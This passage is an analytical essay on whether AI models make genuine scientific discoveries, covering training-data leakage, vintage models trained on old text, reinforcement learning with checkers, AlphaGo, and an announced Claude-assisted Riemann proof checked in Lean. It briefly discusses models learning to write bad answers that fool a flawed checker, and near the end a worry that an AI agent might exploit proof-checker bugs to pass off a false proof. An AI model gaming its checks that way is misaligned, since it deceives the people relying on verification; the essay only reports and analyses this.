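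The GIANTS test has a similar weakness. Its test papers date from July 2023 onward, but the Qwen3 models came out in 2025, so their pretraining data may include many of these papers. A model trained only on data from before a historical cutoff would avoid this problem.

### Recombination, leakage and discovery

Even when a model's answer is right and appears new, it can be hard to tell how much of it came from people. Co-Scientist's best-known result is an example. Researchers at Imperial College London had worked out how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread among many species of bacteria, but had not yet published the explanation. These pieces build their own protein shells and then need tails, which they take from phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Given only brief background, the system took two days to arrive at the researchers' explanation, which is that the shells can use tails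 from many different phages, so the DNA can enter many kinds of bacteria.

The system couldn't have copied an unpublished paper, but members of the same group had already reported in 2023 that these pieces of DNA spread using tails taken from phages. The system therefore didn't have to come up with that idea, though it still had to work out that tails from different phages would let the DNA enter different hosts.

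In some cases the whole answer is already in print. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In October 2025, mathematicians using GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. One solution was about twenty years old. An OpenAI executive posted that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, which sounded as if it had solved them itself. Bloom objected that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and the executive deleted the post.

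Finding those papers was still useful, because specialists can't use a solution they don't know about, but the model created no new knowledge. Another Erdős problem, number 281, is harder to classify. GPT-5.2 Pro proved it in January 2026, and a reader of the site then noticed that it followed from two theorems published decades earlier. Erdős had helped to prove one of them, yet even he had missed the implication. The model's proof took a different route, so it had not simply looked up the answer.

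A dispute in biology shows how hard such questions can be to settle. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did. That month CNN reported, in "Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy", that a team at the University of Copenhagen had unpublished work on what Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a former doctoral researcher there, called "essentially the same finding". The team had shared this work with Claude.

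If Claude had trained on those conversations, the finding could have leaked into the model. Anthropic said in September that Claude had not trained on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not read them, according to *The New York Times* in "Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?". Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The two groups may also have reached the same result independently. Scientists often make the same discovery at about the same time, because published work has brought it within reach of several groups.

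A full record of the instructions people gave the agents would help show how much those people guided the search. To test for leakage through training, Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team's conversations. If that model also found the system, the result would count as a discovery by the usual standard in biology, even though the DNA sequences were public, because someone still had to recognize the system in them.

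### A one-time dividend or a lasting source

Researchers have published for centuries without a machine that could connect everything they wrote, so many connections between their results have gone unnoticed. One view is that models will find the most valuable ones within a few years, and that further discoveries of this kind will then depend on new publications. For example, each overlooked solution to an Erdős problem can be found only once. If researchers start asking a model for relevant work in other fields before they begin a project, fewer connections will go unnoticed.

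Swanson and Smalheiser give a reason to expect a continuing supply of these discoveries. As science grows, specialties split, so each stays small enough for its members to follow while the number of specialties rises. The number of possible connections between them therefore grows much faster than the literature. In a literature of 100 million papers, each new paper can be paired with 100 million others. A conclusion that passes a test can also serve as a premise for further conclusions.

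A rough calculation combines the two views. If researchers publish 3 million papers a year, the literature grows by 3% and the number of pairs of papers by about 6%. Suppose the useful share of pairs stays constant and models clear the backlog in five years while keeping up with new connections. Each year, they would find connections equal to about 26% of the original backlog, with 20% from the backlog and 6% from new papers. After five years, the rate would fall to about 6% and then slowly rise.

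The later rate could well be lower, since many new papers mostly restate old ones. If each paper had useful connections to the same number of others however large the literature became, the total number of useful connections would grow by only 3% a year, and the rate would fall from 23% to 3%. On either assumption, much of the progress in the first few years would come from work that others had already done, as with China's catch-up growth in Yudkowsky's example, so it would be a poor guide to later progress.

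The backlog will probably run out at different times in different fields, because some discoveries take longer to check than others. Mathematicians can often have a computer check a proof, while the fish-oil trial needed 32 patients and 17 weeks to test a single connection. Some problems may not be in the backlog, because their solutions need constructions that nobody has published.

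## Tests of whether models can rediscover later science

To test whether a model can rediscover later science, researchers pick a past discovery, train a model only on text from before it, and pose the problem. Leaving the discovery out of the training text is the surest way to keep the model from recalling it.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) discusses an ambitious test of this kind from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

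The Einstein Test is a proposed procedure for checking whether an AI system can rediscover a scientific breakthrough. Developers first submit the design of their system. Experts then choose a breakthrough, collect what people knew before it, and describe the puzzles facing scientists at the time. The system can train on this collection and request experiments, and the experts supply results that the period's equipment could have produced. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

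A model's success on such a test means little if later knowledge slipped into its training text or the instructions. Even asking for a new theory of gravity helps the model a lot, because few physicists in 1911 thought one was needed, and Einstein had to decide that for himself. A failure also shows less than it seems to, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

### Models trained on old text

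A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen historical date, its knowledge cutoff. The largest public one appears to be talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law.

The researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature and calculated how improbable each one was according to talkie, in bits per byte of text. Improbability rises for events after 1930, most noticeably for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

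Levine and colleagues hope to develop this into a measure of forecasting ability, but for now it also reflects unfamiliar wording. A description of a satellite launch is surprising partly because nobody foresaw the launch and partly because its vocabulary barely existed in 1930. A model could assign a high probability to another world war and still assign a low one to the wording of the news. The curve is better evidence that the cutoff kept later text out of the training data than that the model can forecast. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found the same pattern with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise was higher for events after the cutoff in vintage models, but about the same for all periods in a modern model from Meta.

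To test how training on old text affects general ability, Levine and colleagues trained a second model on modern web pages, with the same design and the same amount of computation. The modern model did better on average in standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 cut the gap roughly in half, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. So a good part of the gap came from the older model's ignorance of the modern world. The researchers suspect that the rest comes from badly transcribed text and a different mix of subjects.

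They also tested whether vintage models could learn to write Python, a programming language from about 1990. The prompt contained a few example programs, and a model got 100 attempts at each new problem. The vintage models did far worse than modern ones but improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt showed a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie changed one plus sign to a minus sign to write the function that undoes the shift.

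That may reflect some grasp of what it means to undo an operation, as Levine and colleagues suggest. But a model that copies an example and makes small random edits will also sometimes find the right one in 100 attempts. Comparing how often the model made this change with how often it made equally small but useless ones would help to separate the two explanations.

Later knowledge leaked into talkie despite its cutoff. Levine and colleagues found that it could name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936 and list New Deal laws, and that it had some knowledge of the United Nations and the postwar division of Germany. Such leaks happen when a catalogue gives the wrong date for a document, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. The researchers had filtered the text with software that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it evidently missed some. A few leaked facts about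 presidents do little harm to a coding test, but a single modern footnote on curved space could ruin a test of whether a model can rediscover general relativity.

Modern ideas can also enter when developers turn a model into a chatbot. Levine and colleagues used one version of Claude to judge talkie's answers during training and another to hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, their model with a 1913 cutoff. They built its practice answers from old documents and allowed only words from the source passage, plus common ones such as "the".

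### A pre-1900 model and modern physics

Michael Hla trained a smaller vintage model, GPT-1900, to see whether it could rediscover the physics of the early twentieth century. Hla first trained the 3.29-billion-parameter model on 22 billion tokens from before 1900, then on physics texts and example answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. The prompts in this last stage described observations such as radioactive decay, the glow of hot bodies, and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model had to work out why nineteenth-century physics could not explain them.

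One stage of the project, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, scored 0.58 on Hla's physics evaluation, and Hla reports that a later version did better. Hla says users should expect the model to perform well only on physics prompts.

A model that scored well on these problems would still be some way from making a discovery. The prompts pick out the observations that overturned classical physics, but in 1899 nobody could be sure which of the many unexplained results mattered. Explaining why an old theory fails is also easier than finding its replacement. Hindsight can also enter through the reinforcement learning, because the person who designed the rewards knew how physics turned out.

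Hla's companion model, *GPT-1905*, is the same size and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. Its training text ends just before Einstein's 1905 papers, so it would suit a test on special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of space and time. But models of this size can do very little science. Luo and colleagues gave several models multiple-choice science questions from school exams. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

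| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% | 24% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% | 28% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% | 36% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 51% | 28% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% | 52% |

These are the basic versions of the models, before any extra training in physics or conversation. GPT-1900 does no better than guessing on the harder questions. Some of those questions use modern terms, which puts it at a disadvantage, but a model that does poorly on school science is unlikely to rediscover quantum theory.

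By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, talkie's training took about 2 × 10²² operations. That is roughly a fifteenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and no one expected GPT-3 to discover new physics. Today's leading models are far larger, and reinforcement learning has taught them to reason at length before answering. If talkie fails to find relativity, that is almost no evidence about whether they could have found it. Success would be much more informative, because if a leak-free model this weak reached special relativity from a neutral prompt, a stronger one could presumably do more.

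A series of models of increasing size would show whether rediscovery improves with scale. Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but it does not seem to have come out by early December. They estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Current models train on many times as much, so old text will probably run out long before vintage models catch up with them.

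Much of the old text is also in poor condition, because software transcribes it from scanned pages and often turns decorative type or complicated layouts into nonsense. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30% as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts, which are worse for these tests than gibberish.

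Language is also a problem for the relativity test, because Einstein and many of the physicists he argued with published in German, while talkie trained mainly on English. A German model should be feasible, since *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish from before 1918 and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese. But the Polish collection has only 3.1 billion words, and a usable German collection would need to be far larger.

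A more recent cutoff would ease most of these difficulties. Luo and colleagues note that other researchers have trained families of models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, mainly to test financial forecasts without hindsight. The largest has 4 billion parameters. A much larger model with a cutoff of, say, 2012 could train on plenty of clean digital text and then be tested on more than a decade of later discoveries. Most of those would be less famous than relativity, as most scientific discoveries are.

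### Hiding the name of a discovery

Researchers can also prevent recall by disguising the discovery, which lets them test current models without retraining them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on five cases in which two explanations competed. The model had to identify which explanation was a reinterpretation, meaning that it gives the same predictions as the other with less machinery. For example, Einstein's special relativity predicts the same measurements as Hendrik Lorentz's earlier theory but doesn't need the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light waves.

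The model saw each case with its real names, then with meaningless labels in place of every name, and then with meaningless labels but without the statistics on how well each explanation fitted the data. It answered each version of each case 12 times. Guessing would score 50%.

| Case | Real names | Renamed | Renamed, no statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
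| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All five cases | 87% | 48% | 53% |

Renaming the terms lowered overall accuracy from 87% to about chance. Relativity was the exception, because renaming the symbols leaves its formulas intact, and one expression, 1/√(1 − v²), is recognizable under any labels. On the other four cases, the model chose correctly in only 17 of 48 trials with renamed terms, somewhat worse than guessing. The study concludes that on these five cases the model behaved as if it were recalling the answer rather than judging the explanations.

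The invented cases make that conclusion less certain. The model has no history to recall for them, yet real names raised its score from 25% to 83%. Names must also help in some other way, perhaps by indicating what kind of thing each quantity is. A human physicist would also do worse if arbitrary labels replaced every term in a problem. A fairer disguise might set the problem in an invented world with meaningful names, so that the model couldn't recall the answer but could still use what it understands about waves or crystals.

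The experiment tested one fairly small model on five cases, so it supports little more than a warning. The model also only had to choose between two finished explanations, which is much easier than producing one. Still, the experiment shows that a model's success on a famous discovery is poor evidence of judgement when the names are visible, and that removing the names may not be enough if the mathematics is also famous.

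### Rare facts and the capacity to discover

Rediscovery tests measure whether a model reached a particular answer. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) instead examine what in the training text allows a model to produce true statements it has never seen. They attribute this ability to the share of facts that are "monofacts", meaning facts that appear exactly once in the text.

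The idea comes from a 1953 paper by the statistician I. J. Good on counting species. Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only specimens of their species in the collection. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 200 in 1,000, or 20%. If nearly every species had turned up several times, there would probably be few left to find. Similarly, if many facts appear only once in a body of text, there are probably many related facts it doesn't contain.

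Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this idea in 2024 to explain why language models make things up. A calibrated model gives statements a probability close to their actual probability. If 20% of the facts in its training text are monofacts, it should give about 20% of its probability to statements it hasn't seen. When nothing distinguishes true unseen statements from false ones, as with strangers' birthdays, nearly all of the unseen statements will be false, because there are many more wrong birthdays than right ones.

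Scientific facts have more structure. A chemist who knows many compounds can guess which untried ones are likely to exist. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a frontier of plausible unseen statements, each with a probability of being true between α and β. Leaving out some correction terms that are usually small, their result is

α(1 − ρ)(μ − c) ≤ D ≤ β(μ + c).

D is the expected share of the model's output that consists of discoveries, meaning true statements absent from its training text. μ is the monofact rate, and c measures how badly calibrated the model is. ρ is the share of the model's probability on unseen statements that goes to implausible ones outside the frontier.

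If μ = 0.2, c = 0.02, α = 0.1, β = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5 (values invented for illustration), the lower bound is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.009 and the upper bound is 0.4 × 0.22 = 0.088. Between 0.9% and 8.8% of what the model writes would then be discoveries.

A second result is that, for each discovery on the frontier, the expected number of false statements there is between (1 − β)/β and (1 − α)/α. With the same invented values, that is between 1.5 and 9. A model could make fewer mistakes by keeping to safer statements, but its discoveries would be more routine.

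The upper bound is weaker than it may look. Reinforcement learning, by design, moves a model away from the frequencies in its training text, which can raise c and therefore the bound. The false statements also matter less when something can filter them out before anyone relies on them. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to measure α and β for a real science, and they put more weight on their experiments.

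In the first test, two open models with 20 and 12 billion parameters had to give a material's exact formula from its elements, some desired properties and a description of its crystal structure that left out the composition. The models, whose knowledge cutoffs were in mid-2024, were trained on a November 2024 copy of a public materials database and tested on formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 copy.

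Uzunoglu and colleagues prepared training sets of equal size in which the share of monofacts ranged from 0% to 100%. They counted an example as a monofact if no other example in the set had the same combination of elements. Both models named more of the new materials as this share rose, whether they had one attempt or 16, and with or without extra training on worked reasoning. The second experiment gave the same result in genetics, where the models had to find the one change to a stretch of 200 DNA letters that would produce a given level of activity in three types of human cell.

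More monofacts also led to more false answers when the smaller details of the test matched the training data, as the theory predicts. The researchers tested this on materials they had held back from training, taken from the 2024 copy of the database.

After three or five passes over the second-stage data instead of one, discovery no longer rose with the share of monofacts. The extra passes helped when there were few monofacts but did harm when there were many, apparently because they made the models badly calibrated. This harm is in addition to the worse predictions that Lovelace and colleagues measured when text was repeated. Monofacts from genetics also helped the models find materials, but only if the training data included materials too.

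A set with more monofacts will usually cover more combinations of elements, so variety alone could explain the result. To rule this out, the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that all contained 5,000 combinations, and discovery still rose with the share of monofacts. But raising that share also concentrated the other examples in fewer combinations. With no monofacts, every combination had two examples, while with 40%, 4,000 combinations had one example and 1,000 had six. A model might learn something from a few combinations with six examples each that it can't learn from many with two, so the single examples may not explain the whole increase.

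These experiments also use "discovery" in a modest sense. The prompt supplied the elements and the structure, and the model succeeded if it filled in a record that other people had already added to a database. This resembles much of ordinary materials science, but it reveals little about whether a model could find a new kind of theory. The results still suggest that developers who filter out rare and odd material, or repeat a small set of good pages many times, could be removing some of what helps a model go beyond its text.

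### Einstein's leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better training text would be enough. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he argues that language models are structurally unable to take the step that led Einstein to general relativity. He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to a friend. In the diagram, a scientist goes from experience to basic assumptions by an intuitive jump, deduces consequences from them, and checks those consequences against experience.

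Zahavy then considers three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds general patterns in data, and language models are good at it. But Newton's theory of gravity already fitted the data almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, and might well have assumed that Vulcan existed to explain the drift.

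Deduction works out what follows from assumptions, and Zahavy thinks models could do much of Einstein's deductive work. A model might notice that Maxwell's theory of light contradicts Newton's absolute time. Given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, it could plausibly derive the equations of general relativity. It might even have avoided a two-year delay that began in 1913, when Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption about weak gravity.

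The remaining kind of reasoning is abduction, the invention of an explanation for something puzzling. In 1907 Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. Someone in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which physicists call the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks Einstein reached this principle by imagining a physical sensation, and that a system with only text has no sensations to imagine.

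The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* presents Zahavy's argument that language models can choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. Zahavy argues that they can't invent a cause that nobody has yet put into words. For that, he recommends training AI in simulated worlds where it can act, for example by cutting a lift's cable and seeing what happens.

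If this is right, a lot of physics could be out of reach for models trained on text. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also reports that about 65% of 532 prize-winning contributions, mostly in physics, changed how scientists describe nature rather than only adding facts or instruments. But a language model classified the contributions, and few of these changes can have been as radical as Einstein's.

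Zahavy's argument about errors applies to training more than to use. Training needs a prediction error, but a trained model can work on a problem without one, since someone can ask it where two theories conflict. Physicists in Einstein's time faced such a conflict, because Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. Besides Einstein, Henri Poincaré, Max Abraham and Gunnar Nordström all worked on theories of gravity that would fit with relativity, without waiting for new data.

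Other important ideas in physics came from the same kind of conflict. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* recounts that physicists proposed a property of quarks called colour because one known particle would otherwise have broken a basic rule of quantum theory. They also inferred that a Higgs particle should exist below a certain energy, because without it some calculated probabilities would stop making sense. Neither step seems to depend on imagining how anything feels.

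It is also doubtful that discovering the equivalence principle requires a body. Einstein had never been in an accelerating box in deep space and had to imagine it using familiar ideas about falling and pushing, which books describe at length. Physicists had known for centuries that all objects fall at the same rate, and by Einstein's day they had checked the underlying equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion. A model trained on these facts could in principle propose that gravity and acceleration are the same, along with thousands of worse ideas, and then deduce what each would imply. Einstein's account is good evidence of how he found the idea, but it can't show that there is no other way to find it.

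Zahavy limits the proposal about simulated worlds to the physical sciences, so the proofs of open conjectures that AI systems produced in 2026 don't refute it. But some of those proofs depend on new constructions, which makes it harder to believe that language models can only rearrange what people have already put into words.

A vintage model could eventually help to settle the dispute, but Hassabis's cutoff of 1911 is too late. Einstein published an early form of the equivalence principle in 1907 and returned to it in a 1911 paper on the bending of light. German physics journals up to 1911 therefore already contain the idea that Zahavy considers the bottleneck, although several of Einstein's other assumptions date from 1912 and 1913. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on text up to mid-1907 and the other on text up to the end of 1911. If only the second model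 derived general relativity, that would support Zahavy. If the first did too, with no later text leaked into its training data and no hints in the prompt, Zahavy would be wrong. At the size of today's vintage models, both would almost certainly fail.

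## New results from generating answers and checking them

A model can learn things that its training text doesn't contain if it can find out which of its answers are good. In reinforcement learning with a checker, the model tries many answers, learns from the ones that pass, and tries again, often on harder problems.

Suppose a model finds a useful method once in 50 attempts. A thousand attempts produce about 20 successes, and training on those might raise the rate to one in two. A harder problem that needs the method twice would take about 2,500 attempts before this training and about four afterward. The second round of training can therefore use solutions that the first round was unlikely to produce.

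### What the loop needs

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, divides this kind of progress into three ingredients: generation of new variants, selection of those that work, and open-ended accumulation, in which later variants build on earlier successes. Evolution and science both have all three. Byrnes imagines mathematicians locked in a building for a month with only pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, although nobody gave them new data.

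Byrnes used this list to criticize Pope, whose account of human success dealt mostly with how much people pass on to each other. A language model that has absorbed human culture can suggest ideas, but if it can't reject the bad ones and build on the rest, people have to do that for it. Like Kulveit, Byrnes noted that what a model worked out in a conversation did not last.

Selection can test ideas against new evidence from outside, such as an experiment, or it can rely on discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with what people already know. Natural selection uses only outside evidence, while mathematicians relied almost entirely on discernment until recently because they had no software to check their proofs. Most research needs both, and Byrnes compares evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel. Someone has to decide which experiment is worth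 doing and what its result means, and some researchers make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement.

Byrnes quotes a narrower condition from Pope, that a system can improve by itself in a field only if it is better at telling its good outputs from its bad ones than at producing good ones. Many people, for example, can judge jokes much more reliably than they can write them.

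When good answers are rare, a checker with even a small error rate can approve more bad answers than good ones, and the same problem can arise in a search through pairs of papers. If one answer in 1,000 is good and the checker misjudges 1% of answers, it approves about ten bad answers for every good one. Training on the approved answers would then mostly teach the model to write bad answers that look good to the checker.

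Byrnes thinks Pope's condition is right but incomplete, because discernment can improve. People who spend years on mathematics get better at sensing which ideas are true and important, even without a proof checker. A model that could do the same would depend much less on outside checkers.

### Go with and without human games

DeepMind built Go programs both with and without human games, so Go is an unusually clean test of how far a perfect checker can replace human knowledge. The first AlphaGo began by imitating human players. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes training a network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. The program then improved by playing itself. In March 2016 a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's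 best players, four games to one.

AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and a neural network with random weights, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). The network gave a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before every move, the program used the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. At the end of the game, the rules determined the winner. The network was then trained to predict the search's moves and the actual winner, which improved later searches.

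The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, or about 19 a second. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, although that version had taken months to train. After three days it beat that version 100 games to none. A larger AlphaGo Zero, which trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master. Master used nearly the same method but had first trained on human games, and it had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online.

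Human games gave AlphaGo a head start, but AlphaGo Zero learned faster and overtook it in a day and a half. Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network to imitate human experts. That network remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught network was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and later preferred some new ones.

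AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games partly because Go has exact rules and a computer can play it very quickly, but also because even random play produces a winner. The program's first games were terrible, but each one showed which side's moves had worked better, so the program could start learning at once.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a language model already gained in pretraining. They test this with pass-at-k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

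1 − (1 − p)^k.

In a hypothetical test of 100 problems, a model solves each problem in 5% of attempts before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it solves each of 60 problems in 90% of attempts and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can solve fewer problems in total. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models caught up and passed them. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter original model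 was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, while narrowing the range of solutions they tried.

With so many attempts, however, some right answers are luck. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition that these studies often use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have about a 63% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,000 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a right answer only if a second model also rated the reasoning as sound. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the AIME even at 1,024 attempts.

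Another reply was that the training runs had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The starting model failed some puzzles however many attempts it made, while the trained model solved them almost every time. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, training did not widen the range of problems it could solve and sometimes narrowed it, as Yue and colleagues had found.

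Experiments with made-up skills help reconcile these results. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model invented operations on strings of letters. Reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations then enabled the model to combine more than two, while training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning produced real gains when the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do and pretraining had included at least a little relevant material. So reinforcement learning seems to build new skills mainly by combining skills the model learned in pretraining.

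The distinction between bringing out an ability and adding one also fades as solutions get longer. Suppose a proof needs 200 correct steps and a pretrained model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof is about 1 in 10⁶⁰. In one sense the model could already write the proof, but all the computers on Earth would never find it by sampling. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, about one attempt in seven succeeds. The tests of 2025 mostly used short problems with known answers, where a few hundred attempts could make up for the lack of training. In 2026, AI systems solved problems nobody had solved before, with proofs far too long to find through repeated attempts alone.

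### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeta function is a formula whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed, so the hypothesis would limit how irregular the primes can be. There are 455,052,511 primes below 10 billion, and the standard estimate is too high by about 3,100. If the hypothesis is true, this error can grow only roughly as fast as the square root of the upper limit, which is 100,000 for 10 billion.

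On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. According to *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), the difficulty lies in one estimate, an upper limit on certain sums over primes that holds throughout stretches of the number line starting as far out as one likes. A nontrivial zero of the zeta function to the right of the critical line would contradict this limit. Since the nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line, none can lie to the left either. These last two steps use methods mathematicians already understood well.

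The estimate builds on an older idea. In the 1940s André Weil proved a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, and in 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary way to prove it. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, where a function is zero many times over at the same point. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge explains that the proof imitates multiplicity with theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √X of them in a row for a sum of length X, or about a thousand for a sum over the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

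It is not yet clear how much of the proof is new. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. So far the proof seems to rely on a new connection. The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, reports that mathematicians have not yet found any new kind of mathematics in it. Zador used Claude to sort the steps of five long proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof used 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. These figures are rough because software did the sorting, partly from file names, but they fit the idea that a model gains from having read every field's literature.

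Zador compares the search with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining far more moves than a person could. AlphaGo is probably a better comparison, because a chain of a thousand theta lifts is far too specific to find by going through the possibilities. Claude must have had some sense of which steps were promising.

Alpöge contributed the direction. According to the announcement, Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then overtook Alpöge. Anthropic also describes an earlier attempt by Claude that did not resolve the hypothesis but extended other mathematicians' results on the zeta function's zeros. The contrast suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, though the model may also have improved in between. OpenAI's AI contributed as well. The timeline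 begins on 6 October with its result related to Stepanov's method and ends 41 days later with the finished proof.

Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and explains that Alpöge had not yet mastered all the mathematics around the argument and didn't want to post a huge, unreadable document. So the proof's correctness had to be established before anyone understood it.

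That took a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof on four grounds. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports tests in which one of these checkers took only 28 minutes to check the whole proof. Checking the proof was vastly easier than finding it, which is the gap Pope described.

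Proof checkers can have faults too, and Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models found a series of bugs in them earlier in the year. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug to pass off a false proof, though Breitner had not seen one do so without being asked. Breitner responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own reliability, which was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

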